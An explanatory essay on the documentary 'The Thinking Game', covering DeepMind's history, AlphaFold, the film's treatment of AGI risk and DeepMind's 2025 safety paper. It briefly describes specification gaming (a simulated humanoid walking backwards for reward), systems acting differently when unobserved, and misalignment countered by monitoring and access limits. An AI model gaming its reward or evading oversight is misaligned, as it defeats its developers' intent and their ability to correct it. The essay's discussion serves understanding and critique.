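# How Greg Kohs's "The Thinking Game" presents AGI risk and DeepMind's mission

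## The film, its makers and its subject

*The Thinking Game* is a 2024 documentary about DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, and Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. The American film-maker Greg Kohs directed the 83-minute film. He tells the story of Hassabis's lifelong wish to build a machine with general intelligence alongside that of a DeepMind team's work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

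DeepMind started in 2010. In a short account of its history, Google DeepMind describes the early laboratory as a mixture of machine learning, neuroscience, engineering, mathematics and simulation. The laboratory became known for programs that learned to play games on their own. Google bought the company in 2014. In April 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, and named the combined group Google DeepMind.

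Hassabis was a chess prodigy who worked for a video games studio before university, studied computer science at Cambridge and later took up neuroscience, hoping to find ideas for AI in the brain. He and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The other founder with a large part in the film is Shane Legg, a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and, according to the host who introduces him at an early talk, classical ballet. Hassabis recalls thinking that someone in his neuroscience building ought to share his interest in general intelligence, and then Legg's name came up.

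They called their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. About an hour into the film, a speaker defines full AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. Its opposite is a program built for one job, such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One speaker points out at about 45 minutes that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Kasparov could also do everything else people do.

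Others connected with the film use a looser standard. The Film Collaborative's *The Thinking Game*, a booking page for festivals and cinemas, describes DeepMind's goal as AI that matches or surpasses people "on a wide range of tasks", which is much less than any task. About 12 minutes into the film, a speaker says that a program that had learned some fifty Atari games was the first thing one could call a general intelligence. The program could not read a page or hold a conversation, so it did not meet the definition given later in the film.

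### Production and funding

The project grew out of an earlier film, as Kohs and his producer, Gary Krieg, explained in an interview, Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*. In 2016 DeepMind was about to send AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, to Seoul to play Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hassabis asked whether Google Creative Lab, where Krieg then worked, could send a camera crew. Kohs had already worked for the Lab, and Krieg and his colleagues trusted him. They decided to film in London as well, in the weeks before the match, and by the second day in Seoul they knew they had a feature film, not just a record of an event.

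That film was the 90-minute *AlphaGo* (2017). Its production company, Moxie Pictures, credits Kohs as director and director of photography and Krieg as one of three producers. Kohs then stayed on to film the laboratory's other research. Google says *The Thinking Game* took five years to shoot. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026) reports that Kohs and Krieg worked at the laboratory from 2018 to 2024, after Hassabis asked Kohs how one would document a turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project.

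Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that he and Krieg had clearance to go anywhere in the laboratory, provided they did not tell one group of researchers what another was doing. According to The Express Tribune, their access included secure areas that some staff did not know about, and much of the filming took place on Hassabis's commutes and late at night in his home.

When the filmmakers came across the protein team, Kohs read up on the problem and learned that whoever solved it might win a Nobel Prize. He pinned a card with a sketch of a medal to the production's bulletin board and gave it the code name "ABBA". When Hassabis asked about the card, the filmmakers told him only the code name. Krieg, however, said that nobody expected a Nobel on the first day with the team, and that the problem looked as if it would take many years to solve.

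Kohs had spent ten years at NFL Films, the American football league's film company, and had no scientific training. He says in a statement accompanying Elon University's *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17* that much of the jargon went over his head, so he filmed furrowed brows and disappointed gazes. Test audiences found too much science in his early cuts, and he cut some of it. The finished film therefore shows what AlphaFold achieved and how its makers felt about it, but explains very little about how it works.

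Google paid for the film and kept the copyright, according to an Express Tribune article that draws on Ben Cohen's reporting for The Wall Street Journal. The production companies were Reel As Dirt, Cityspeak Films and Across the Pond Productions, although Apple TV lists only the first two. The Film Collaborative credits Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes as executive producers, Steve Sander as editor and Dan Deacon as composer. It also lists Kohs, the director, as cinematographer and co-producer.

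It is only partly clear how many of these people Google employed. Krieg worked at Google Creative Lab when *AlphaGo* began, but it is unclear from the interview whether he was still there during the later film. Kohs had done work for the Lab. The credits list no employer for Dore or Fildes, and no source establishes whether either worked for DeepMind or Google.

No source establishes who had final cut, the right to decide which version audiences see. Owning the copyright would have put Google in a strong position, but this is an inference. The closest thing to a recorded instruction is Krieg's recollection that Hassabis told the filmmakers early on to focus on why the researchers were doing the work rather than how. Krieg liked the advice as a storyteller, but it came from the film's main subject, and the finished film follows it closely.

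### Release and audience

The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 7 June 2024, four months before the Nobel announcement, and nobody in the film mentions the prize. Festivals in Vancouver and Tallinn screened it later. Elon University, in North Carolina, held one of the first US campus screenings in October 2024, and Selig Film News' *THE THINKING GAME* records showings in American cinemas through the In Real Life Movie Club. Amazon, iTunes and Google offered it for streaming from 7 February 2025.

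*The Thinking Game* was in British cinemas from 21 March 2025. The British Board of Film Classification's database lists Dartmouth Films as the distributor and gives an earlier release date, 22 February.

The film found a much larger audience online. To mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary, Google announced that the film would be free on DeepMind's YouTube channel from 25 November 2025. About a month later, Hassabis posted that it had passed 200 million views in four weeks, according to Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025). By 19 January 2026, The Express Tribune put the count close to 300 million. These figures count views, so they don't show how many people watched all 83 minutes. No known report says whether Google paid to promote the video.

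### Running order

Kohs tells the story out of chronological order. He opens around the time of the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, goes back to the company's founding, and twice cuts away from the laboratory's work to return to Hassabis's youth. The times below are approximate.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | A conversation with an AI system called Alpha; news clips; Hassabis on his life's goal |
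| 3–9 | Founding: Hassabis and Legg meet, look for investors and set up DeepMind in secrecy |
| 9–13 | Atari games, beginning with *Pong* and *Breakout* |
| 13–15 | The sale to Google |
| 15–22 | Go: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, then plays Ke Jie of China; its successor AlphaZero learns without human games |
| 22–27 | Hassabis's childhood in competitive chess |
| 27–30 | Simulated bodies learn to stand, walk and run |
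| 30–38 | The video game *StarCraft*, intercut with talk of weapons, surveillance and Robert Oppenheimer |
| 38–48 | Hassabis at the games studio Bullfrog, then at Cambridge, where he hears about protein folding |
| 48–59 | The first protein contest and its disappointing result |
| 59–67 | Discussion of AGI, its arrival and its dangers |
| 67–77 | AlphaFold's success and the release of its predictions |
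| 78–81 | Closing reflections |

Most of the game-playing systems in the first half rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and changes its behaviour to raise its score. For the Atari games, DeepMind combined this method with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and gave the agent only the pixels on the screen and the points. The agent failed at *Pong* for so long that the researchers considered giving up. Then it won a point, and later a game, and three months after that no human could beat it. After 300 games of *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it was about as good as a person. After another 200, it had found that the best strategy was to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

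AlphaGo's makers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaZero began from random play. Like AlphaGo, the *StarCraft* program AlphaStar began by imitating people. It won all ten of its earlier games against professionals before losing a live exhibition match to a player known as MaNa, at about 37 minutes.

The protein contest, CASP, takes place every two years. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and the teams try to predict the shapes. A score above 90 would count as a solution. DeepMind first entered in 2018. It came top and made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 proteins in the hardest category, but biologists could not use the results. It entered again in 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown. About 73 minutes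 into the film, the team's leader reads his colleagues an email from John Moult of CASP congratulating them on their performance.

The eight minutes on AGI fall between these two contests. The film's longest run of warnings therefore comes just after DeepMind's low point with proteins and just before its triumph, and is followed by a success story about medicine and open science.

Alpha returns twice after the opening, in the middle of the AGI discussion and again near the end. Someone points a camera at things and asks Alpha questions. It mistakes a squash racket for a badminton racket, and it places Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* in New York before correcting itself. Nobody in the film explains which of DeepMind's systems Alpha is. The film's title comes from a 1986 television interview in which the young Hassabis is asked what he likes about chess and replies that it is "just a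 good thinking game". Kohs uses the line about 24 minutes in and again as the film's last spoken words.

### Who appears

Hassabis is on screen far more than anyone else and is the only person in Apple TV's cast list apart from the film-makers. The Reviews Hub names Jumper as the second subject, and he is the "John" whom Hassabis puts in charge of the protein "strike team" at about 68 minutes. Legg appears both in old footage of talks and as a colleague looking back. Lee Sedol, Ke Jie and MaNa appear as opponents, and Kasparov appears in archive film. Hassabis got the idea of working on protein folding from Tim Stevens, a friend from Cambridge who was obsessed with it. Two early investors, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, appear briefly in the founding story, Musk as a picture in a company talk.

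Many of the remaining speakers go unnamed in the dialogue. They include a venture capitalist who turns down 99 per cent of the projects he sees, Hassabis's old employer at Bullfrog, one of his Cambridge teachers and a mentor who got to know him after the sale to Google. Members of the AlphaFold team talk about their doubts, and a biologist who has run a laboratory for nearly fifty years explains that most experiments fail. The people who warn about military AI, surveillance and machines more powerful than their makers speak mainly during the *StarCraft* match and in the discussion of AGI.

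## The mission: solving intelligence and using it for science

### The slogan and its variants

DeepMind's best-known statement of purpose is to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Nobody says this sentence in *The Thinking Game*, but parts of it appear in other words. About two minutes into the film, Hassabis says that his life's goal is to solve artificial general intelligence and, "on the way", to use AI as "the ultimate tool" for the world's hardest scientific problems. An acquaintance recalls asking him what he hoped to get out of studying neuroscience, and he replied that he wanted to "solve intelligence". At about seven minutes, in an early company talk, a speaker asks what the mission is and begins, "We summarize it as..." The next line is that DeepMind's mission is to build "the world's first general learning machine".

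The slogan puts science after intelligence, whereas Hassabis's on-screen phrase "on the way" allows for useful science before AGI. AlphaFold fits his phrase better, because DeepMind finished it in 2020 without having built AGI.

Hassabis traces the slogan to 2010. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he said that the two steps were the business plan he took to British venture capitalists, who were "quite confused". He was recalling this sixteen years later, but there is some evidence from the time. A magazine article, JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, opens with a talk that Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, and its first line matches one heard about four and a half minutes into the film. The line is about ways of building AGI and doesn't promise to solve everything else. The full slogan appears in an IBTimes UK report of a Google event held after the 2014 sale,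 where Hassabis also compared DeepMind to the Apollo Programme.

The wording has since changed more than once. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, described the mission as answering the world's biggest questions, with "understanding and recreating intelligence itself" as the means. Google DeepMind now says on its website that it builds AI systems "safely and responsibly" and hopes to advance science, transform work and improve billions of lives. The page still describes AGI as the eventual form of the technology, but it no longer presents solving intelligence as the first step of a plan.

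Hassabis has not given up the old version. He said at Stanford that the laboratory might return to it, and he repeated both steps to The Wall Street Journal in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He had become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that August, according to Enikos' *Google* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of Google DeepMind.

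Hassabis told his Stanford audience that by "everything else" he had originally meant science and medicine, but that the phrase now covers productivity and much more. The film stays close to the original meaning, and nearly all the benefits people describe in it are scientific or medical.

### From games to proteins

Nobody in the film sets out the case for the mission as a formal argument, but the order of the scenes suggests one:

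1. One learning method can master many games.
2. Games are a training ground for general ability.
3. That ability carries over to science.
4. AlphaFold shows the benefit.

The Atari program, DQN, is the evidence that one method can master many games. It used Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning. The "Q" is a function, Q(s, a), that estimates the total future score an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

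r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points the agent has just won, and the rest is the best score it expects from the new situation s′, reduced slightly by γ because later points count for less. An agent with good estimates can play well by choosing the action with the highest Q. A video game has too many possible screens to store in a table, so DeepMind used a neural network to compute Q from the pixels.

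Hassabis said at Stanford that the program received about 20,000 pixels and no other information about where the ball was or how fast it was moving. It lost at *Pong* by 21 points to nil for what felt to him like six months, though it may have been two, while the company's money ran out. Its later success at *Breakout* is more telling than its success at *Pong* because it discovered a trick its makers had not programmed. It learned to get the ball behind the wall, where the ball bounces around and knocks out bricks without the player having to return it. The program found this by trying different actions and keeping what raised the score.

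DeepMind extended the method to 49 games, by its own count. About 12 minutes into the film, a speaker calls the method "a recipe" and explains that DQN could train itself from scratch on a game it had never seen. The same method worked across games, but its generality was limited, because a program that had mastered *Breakout* still had to learn *Pong* from the beginning.

AlphaZero took the same idea further by learning without human games to imitate. It played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did and was always at a suitable level to learn from. At about 22 minutes, a speaker says that AlphaZero could start playing randomly in the morning, be better than any human by tea and be the strongest chess player ever by dinner. AlphaGo had needed months of training. Another speaker says that AlphaZero "doesn't have any rules", which is misleading. Its makers gave it the rules of each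 game, which it needed in order to look ahead, but no human strategy.

AlphaZero could learn chess, Go and other two-player games in which both sides see the whole board. These games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice them as much as its computer allows. About nine minutes into the film, a speaker calls games "the perfect training ground" for AI, as long as researchers are disciplined about how they use them. At 28 minutes, other speakers say the same of simulated worlds. The film shows that agents trained this way become very good at games and at moving simulated bodies, but it offers much less evidence that they gain abilities useful elsewhere.

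There is better evidence outside the film. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaZero and its successor MuZero have helped compress YouTube videos and discover more efficient computer algorithms. These systems came directly from the game-playing work, and the problems they solved are practical. The problems also resemble games, because a computer can try an answer and score it immediately.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis names three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for current methods: a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and an average protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes. He says that in both cases a neural network can learn which few possibilities are worth considering. This is a reasonable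 link between games and proteins. It also means that the method carries over to problems that meet the three conditions, not to science in general.

### How AlphaFold succeeded

The film's account of AlphaFold complicates the link. At about 50 minutes, a member of the team points out that DeepMind's usual projects had unlimited data, because a program could play as many games of chess or Go as the computers allowed. By contrast, biologists had worked out only about 150,000 protein structures in half a century of slow laboratory work, out of some 200 million known proteins. The team began by applying its best existing algorithms, which one member admits was "slightly naive".

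DeepMind beat the second-placed team by nearly 50 per cent at the 2018 CASP contest. But about 57 minutes into the film, a researcher says DeepMind was the best in the world "at a problem the world's not good at".

The team's next attempt relied more on knowledge of proteins. The team's leader says at about 68 minutes that they would need to "incorporate some domain knowledge", meaning what biologists and chemists already knew. A computational biologist had joined the engineers, few of whom had any training in the subject. The team rewrote the system that supplied AlphaFold's training data, and got better results by adding side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. They also discussed using physics as an extra source of data, but worried that AlphaFold might learn the errors in their physical models.

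In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, high enough to count as a solution. The score measures, roughly, what share of a protein's building blocks the prediction puts close to the right place. Nobody in the film gives the number, and the audience hears instead about the congratulatory email and the scientists' astonishment.

The new version was also much faster, although the film's figures disagree. At about 70 minutes, a team member says that it folds "hundreds of thousands a second". Five minutes later, another says that it could fold one or two billion in a month, or fewer than 800 a second. Hassabis says in the interview with Manyika that AlphaFold needed a few seconds per protein and that DeepMind took a year to get through all 200 million. Even so, it was far faster than laboratory methods, which could take months or years to determine one structure.

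At about 76 minutes, a speaker says that DeepMind released "the structures of 200 million proteins". These are predicted structures, each with estimates of how confident the system is in its different parts, which biologists need to decide which parts to rely on. The version of AlphaFold in the film also predicts static structures, although real proteins change shape and interact with one another. Hassabis tells Manyika that AlphaFold 3, a later version, predicts interactions between pairs of molecules, such as two proteins or a protein and DNA.

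### What the success shows

People in the film hope AlphaFold will lead to treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and malaria, and to proteins that could break down plastic. One speaker guesses that every future achievement in biology and chemistry will have some connection to it.

AlphaFold has proved valuable as a research tool. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries use it, and he described work on neglected tropical diseases and on crops that can withstand climate change. Medicines have been slower to arrive. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but 澎湃新闻 reported that October that it was still planning its first human trial. Hassabis acknowledges the gap. He says in McDowell that his field should stop talking about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer", and that there should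 be twenty AlphaFolds.

Even if every hope came true, the film's argument would have a problem, because AlphaFold's success shows what specialised AI can do and does not by itself show what AGI would do. DeepMind built AlphaFold for one task, with expert knowledge of that task. It cannot play Go, read a scientific paper or decide what to study next. Its success might even count against hurrying to build AGI. If specialised systems can deliver such benefits, people could have many of those benefits without first building a machine that can do everything.

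Hassabis accepts much of this. At Stanford he called AlphaFold "a specialized hybrid system" that borrows many ideas from general-purpose systems. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have developed AGI slowly in a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. Meanwhile, researchers would have used parts of the technology to make more specialised tools like AlphaFold. This is a good argument that AGI research can be useful before it is complete, but it is also a concession that the benefits celebrated in the film do not depend on AGI arriving soon.

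AlphaFold's achievement also differs from the one the slogan promises because AlphaFold solved a problem that people had already defined. Biologists had posed the protein problem decades earlier, collected the data and set up a contest to judge the answers. Hassabis tells Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He proposes testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Early in 2026, he thought AI would clearly fail this test. Passing it would require a kind of originality that AlphaFold did not need.

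### General-purpose models and biology

A system that could do biology without being built for it would be better evidence about AGI. For some time there was little such evidence. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory experiments. For its protein work before GPT-6, OpenAI trained a special model, GPT-4b micro, on protein data.

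OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose the candidates. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

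GPT-6 did better when it had an existing protein to work from. In a second experiment, it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (about 70 per cent) bound. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

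These results are more direct evidence than AlphaFold that general ability can carry over to science. They do not yet show a general model replacing the specialised ones, which were still used in the first experiment. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists other limits: binding is only an early step towards a drug, and the models may have memorised some of the material in the computer tests. The models are also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

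GPT-6 comes from a line of models that gained their broad knowledge mainly from text rather than games. About 63 minutes into the film, a speaker says that a system learning from everything people have put on the internet "might just work". Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the success of language models was probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years. He had not expected a system to learn language so well without acting in a real or simulated world. That weakens the film's case for games as the training ground for general ability. Reinforcement learning still has a role, because developers use it to train language models on human feedback, which Hassabis thinks helps connect the models' words to the real world. He now expects large general-purpose models to form the backbone of any AGI, possibly with a few more breakthroughs as important as deep reinforcement learning.

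## The dangers of AGI and the duties of its makers

### The warnings on screen

The film opens with general alarm about AI. Within two minutes, people in news clips call it "definitely concerning" and talk of an arms race, and a newsreader then reports on a summit about its risks. None of them explains what could go wrong, and the specific warnings come later in the film.

| Danger | Minute | Approximate length | Who raises it | What comes next |
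|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use and surveillance | 34–36 | 90 seconds | Unnamed speakers, then Hassabis in an interview | The match resumes |
| Loss of control | 35 | 7 seconds | An unnamed speaker | 24 seconds without dialogue |
| Badly chosen goals and values | 64–65 | 35 seconds | Unnamed speakers, at least one from DeepMind | A question about humanlike AI |
| Humanlike systems that exploit people's feelings | 65 | 15 seconds | Two people in conversation | The Industrial Revolution |
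| Lost jobs | 65 | 18 seconds | An unnamed speaker | Talk of "tremendous opportunity" and responsibility |
| Disinformation | 66 | 12 seconds | Apparently a newsreader, then an unnamed speaker | The claim that AGI is coming regardless |

These passages take up about three of the film's 83 minutes. The cast list in Mansel Stimpson's review for Film Review Daily includes people from outside the laboratory, such as the political scientist Margaret Levi and the journalist Kenneth Cukier, as well as Murray Shanahan, an academic who has worked at DeepMind. It is unclear from the dialogue which of them gives which warning.

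Military use takes up about half the time. It comes up because *StarCraft* is a war game, and one speaker says that people who grew up with games may overlook the "militaristic side" that the public sees. Another says that you can't look at gunpowder "and only make a firecracker", because every technology points in certain directions. The worries that follow are about wars too fast for people to understand and about more powerful surveillance.

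An interviewer then asks Hassabis about a promise he obtained from Google on military work. He replies that technology is "neutral in itself" and that people, companies and governments make it good or bad by how they use it. He adds that he thinks autonomous weapons are "a very bad idea". Next Best Picture's review, which gives the film two out of ten, calls the claim of neutrality empty.

The gunpowder speaker has just denied that technology is neutral, and half an hour later someone else says that it "always embeds our values". Nobody argues the point in detail, although it is important. Technology can fairly be called neutral in some cases of misuse, such as when somebody decides to use a surveillance system to spy on people, but the description doesn't fit loss of control well, because a system might do great harm without anybody choosing a bad use for it.

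Only one question in the film concerns loss of control. At about 35 minutes, a speaker asks how people could "keep power forever" over something much more powerful than they are, and nobody answers. Two later comparisons suggest why a superintelligent system might be hard to control, but neither explains how it could come to have the wrong aims. At about 60 minutes, a speaker says that people imagining what such a system would produce are like a gorilla imagining Einstein's work. At about 67 minutes, another says that an email announcing the arrival of a superior alien civilisation would send every government into emergency meetings.

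The remarks on goals come closer to an explanation. At about 64 minutes, a speaker imagines telling a system to keep humans happy, and asks which humans and what happiness means. These questions are about choosing an aim. Even if everyone agreed on one, the system's makers would still have to get the system to pursue it, and a system trained to raise a score may learn to do so in ways they did not want.

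An earlier scene shows this on a small scale, though nobody in it treats it as a warning. At about 28 minutes, researchers are training a simulated humanoid to stand up, and it gets more points as its centre of gravity rises. It starts walking backwards. One of the researchers explains that the algorithm is trying to maximise its reward and has found that walking backwards is good enough. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the goal as written without doing what its makers intended. The *Breakout* tunnel came from a similar search for points, but that surprise delighted the program's makers.

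In the passage on jobs, the speaker compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, "an incredible moment of displacement", and asks how society will support the people who lose out. Someone shouts "Pause AI!" partway through, and nobody on screen replies. Hassabis has elsewhere described AGI as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. On that estimate, changes that once took a century would take about a decade, leaving workers and governments much less time to adjust.

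Reviewers noticed how briefly the film deals with all this, and the running times confirm it. Stimpson writes that the film raises the question of abuse without debating it, because it is meant to look back on the research, and he finds the result honest. Next Best Picture's reviewer complains that critics of AI get only a few snippets, and compares the film to an advertisement. The two reviewers disagree about whether a history of a laboratory has to examine the dangers of what the laboratory is trying to build.

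### The Manhattan Project

People in and around the film compare DeepMind with the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, but they mean different things by the comparison. When Hassabis asked Kohs how to document a comparable turning point, he was making a claim about historical importance. The claim was bold because, as The Express Tribune notes, AI was then still largely confined to research circles.

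About eight minutes into the film, someone describing DeepMind's first recruits says that "we collected this Manhattan Project, if you like, together to solve AI". Here the comparison is praise for a group of talented people with a single goal. The next few lines describe the company's secrecy. It had no website and a hidden office, and one job candidate sent the address home in case the interview was a scam that ended in kidnapping.

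At about 36 minutes, the comparison becomes a warning. A speaker says that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and Hassabis are both "unleashing a new force upon humanity". A scientist, apparently Hassabis, then says that Oppenheimer and other leaders got caught up in the excitement of seeing whether the bomb was possible and did not think carefully enough about the morals "early enough". He adds that scientists should first try to understand a powerful technology in controlled conditions. Next Best Picture's reviewer attributes the whole comparison to Hassabis, but the person who introduces it refers to Hassabis by name, so is probably someone else.

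Oppenheimer's own words give the warning some support. Scientific American's *The Curious Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes him recalling that, at the first test explosion, he and his colleagues thought of Prometheus and of a "deep sense of guilt in man's new powers". When General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, telephoned after the bombing of Hiroshima to say that appointing Oppenheimer had been wise, Oppenheimer replied that he had his doubts.

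But thinking earlier would not have been enough. Some of the scientists objected before Hiroshima, but they had no power to decide what happened to the bomb. Controlled conditions would not have helped much either. The test in the New Mexico desert was a controlled experiment, but the scientists learned from it only that the bomb worked, which did not settle whether anyone should drop it.

The reasons for hurrying were also different. The historian Alice Lovejoy told the podcast Based on a True Story that the Americans feared Germany would get the bomb first, so they worked on several ways of making the nuclear material at once. Hassabis and Legg had no such enemy in 2010. About four and a half minutes into the film, one of them recalls feeling that they were "the keepers of a secret" that nobody else knew. The bomb project's later history is more useful as a warning to AI companies. Although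 fear of Germany had started the project, it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

The comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb is weakest on control. An atomic bomb has one purpose and no aims of its own, and in 1945 it did the harm its users intended. AGI would have many peaceful uses, and part of the worry is that it might act against everyone's wishes, including those of its makers. The history of the bomb is therefore useful for understanding how scientists and governments behave, but of little help in working out how to control an intelligent system.

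### The case for responsibility

The film's remarks about what AI's makers should do are scattered over half an hour, but together they form an argument. The first premise is that AGI is inevitable. At about 66 minutes, someone at DeepMind says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at DeepMind or not". A few minutes earlier, a speaker worries that it will come faster than people can prepare for. The second premise is that some mistakes will be permanent. Just after AlphaStar's defeat, at about 38 minutes, a speaker says that developers should not "move fast and break things", as Facebook's motto once put it, because they can't risk breaking things and fixing them afterwards. The conclusion is that people need institutions to protect them and that this will take global coordination, although one speaker fears that humanity is getting worse at coordinating.

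The claim about inevitability could mean only that somebody will build AGI eventually. This is plausible, if AGI is possible at all, because many rich companies and governments want it. But it could also mean that DeepMind's choices make no difference to when AGI arrives or what it is like. Only this stronger claim would relieve the laboratory of responsibility for helping to bring AGI about, and people in the film give several reasons to doubt it:

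- At about five minutes, the founders recall that "AI" was almost an embarrassing word among academics and that investors were hard to find. Few others were trying to build AGI.
- At about 13 minutes, a speaker recalls realising that more computing power would "massively" speed up the company's progress towards AGI. DeepMind then sold itself to Google and got the computing power.
- At about 20 minutes, a speaker says that AlphaGo was a wake-up call for China. Another remarks that landing on the moon is easier once somebody else has done it.
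- At about 78 minutes, a speaker compares progress in AI to a boulder rolling down a hill "that we've kicked off".

These people have reason to think their work is important, and they may exaggerate its influence. But if they are even partly right, DeepMind brought AGI closer and can't treat AGI's arrival simply as an outside event to prepare for.

Even if somebody else would eventually build AGI, this does not show that DeepMind should, since every company could give the same excuse. A speaker gives a better reason at about 20 minutes, saying that it will matter "who builds AI, and how it gets built". This would justify taking part if DeepMind were more careful than whoever would take its place, and if its work did not speed up its rivals so much that the extra care was wasted. Nobody in the film tries to show that either condition holds.

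In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview about another documentary on AI, Center for Humane Technology co-founder Tristan Harris says that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows each side's fear of losing to the other. In game theory terms, it changes from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, to an assurance game, where each prefers to stop as long as it can trust the other to stop too. Whether AGI is inevitable would then depend partly on what companies and governments believe, and on whether they can check what the others are doing. "It's gonna happen" is therefore a prediction about people's decisions as well as technology, though Harris's remark doesn't show that companies and governments will manage to stop.

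The call for global coordination raises a similar difficulty. Governments that could agree on institutions strong enough to protect people from AGI could probably also agree to delay it. If they are too divided to agree on a delay, they may not create the institutions either. The speaker who fears that coordination is getting worse seems to see this problem, but nobody discusses what DeepMind should do if coordination fails.

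The premise about permanent mistakes is strongest for loss of control, since makers who can't correct a system may also be unable to switch it off. It is weaker for disinformation or unemployment, which can do lasting damage but leave people able to change the law or retrain. AlphaStar's defeat, by contrast, happened in a controlled setting, and the team could repair the program and play again. That is a good argument for testing systems in games, provided that the testers look for dangerous behaviour as well as skill.

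On this view, "move fast and break things" is wrong, but nobody on screen says how fast DeepMind should move. The advice at about 64 minutes, to be careful about how people use AI and "thoughtful about how we deploy it", concerns what happens after a system exists. Trying to understand a technology in controlled conditions first could constrain DeepMind, but nobody mentions the rule this would require, one that sets which tests a system must pass and who could stop the work if it failed.

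The film soon returns to urgency. At about 67 minutes, a speaker calls AGI's arrival the most important moment people have ever faced. Half a minute later, Hassabis tells his staff to "go as fast as possible". He is talking about AlphaFold, where haste did little harm, so he isn't contradicting the earlier warnings. But near the end, at about 80 minutes, a speaker says that anyone who wants to steward the AI future responsibly must treat every moment as vital, which makes responsibility another reason to hurry. Hassabis later wished for a slower, CERN-style approach. This goes further than anything in the film, but it was not a plan for his own laboratory.

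### Safety research, on screen and off

The film shows no alignment experiments or safety tests of AI systems. The word "alignment" never comes up, nobody mentions human extinction, and the phrase "AI safety" occurs only in the news report about the summit. The film comes closest to alignment research in a short conversation at about 65 minutes, when a speaker asks what it would mean to give "our agents" the values people hold dear. At about 59 minutes, it also briefly presents plans for an observation area where researchers can evaluate what is going on in real time, but the speakers are excited about studying civilisations of agents and don't mention looking for danger.

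The conversations with Alpha are a kind of test of what it can recognise and explain. In one, someone shows it a picture and asks whether an astronaut called Mark is in danger, and it says no, because the dinosaur is not real. Testing its safety would mean checking other things, such as whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

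DeepMind does research of this sort. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which counts Legg among its authors, appeared in April 2025, after the film's premiere but seven months before its free release on YouTube. The paper deals with harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole and divides them into four areas:

- **Misuse**: a person uses AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment**: an AI system knowingly does harm that its developers did not intend.
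- **Mistakes**: a system does harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks**: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one clearly at fault.

The paper concentrates on technical answers to misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers would look for dangerous capabilities early, then use security, access restrictions and monitoring to keep them from people who might exploit them. Developers have two defences against misalignment. They first try to build an aligned model, partly through amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work too complex for them to judge alone. They then monitor the model and limit its access to other systems to reduce the harm it can do if the training has failed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can strengthen both defences. The hope is to eventually combine these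 methods in safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a particular system is safe enough.

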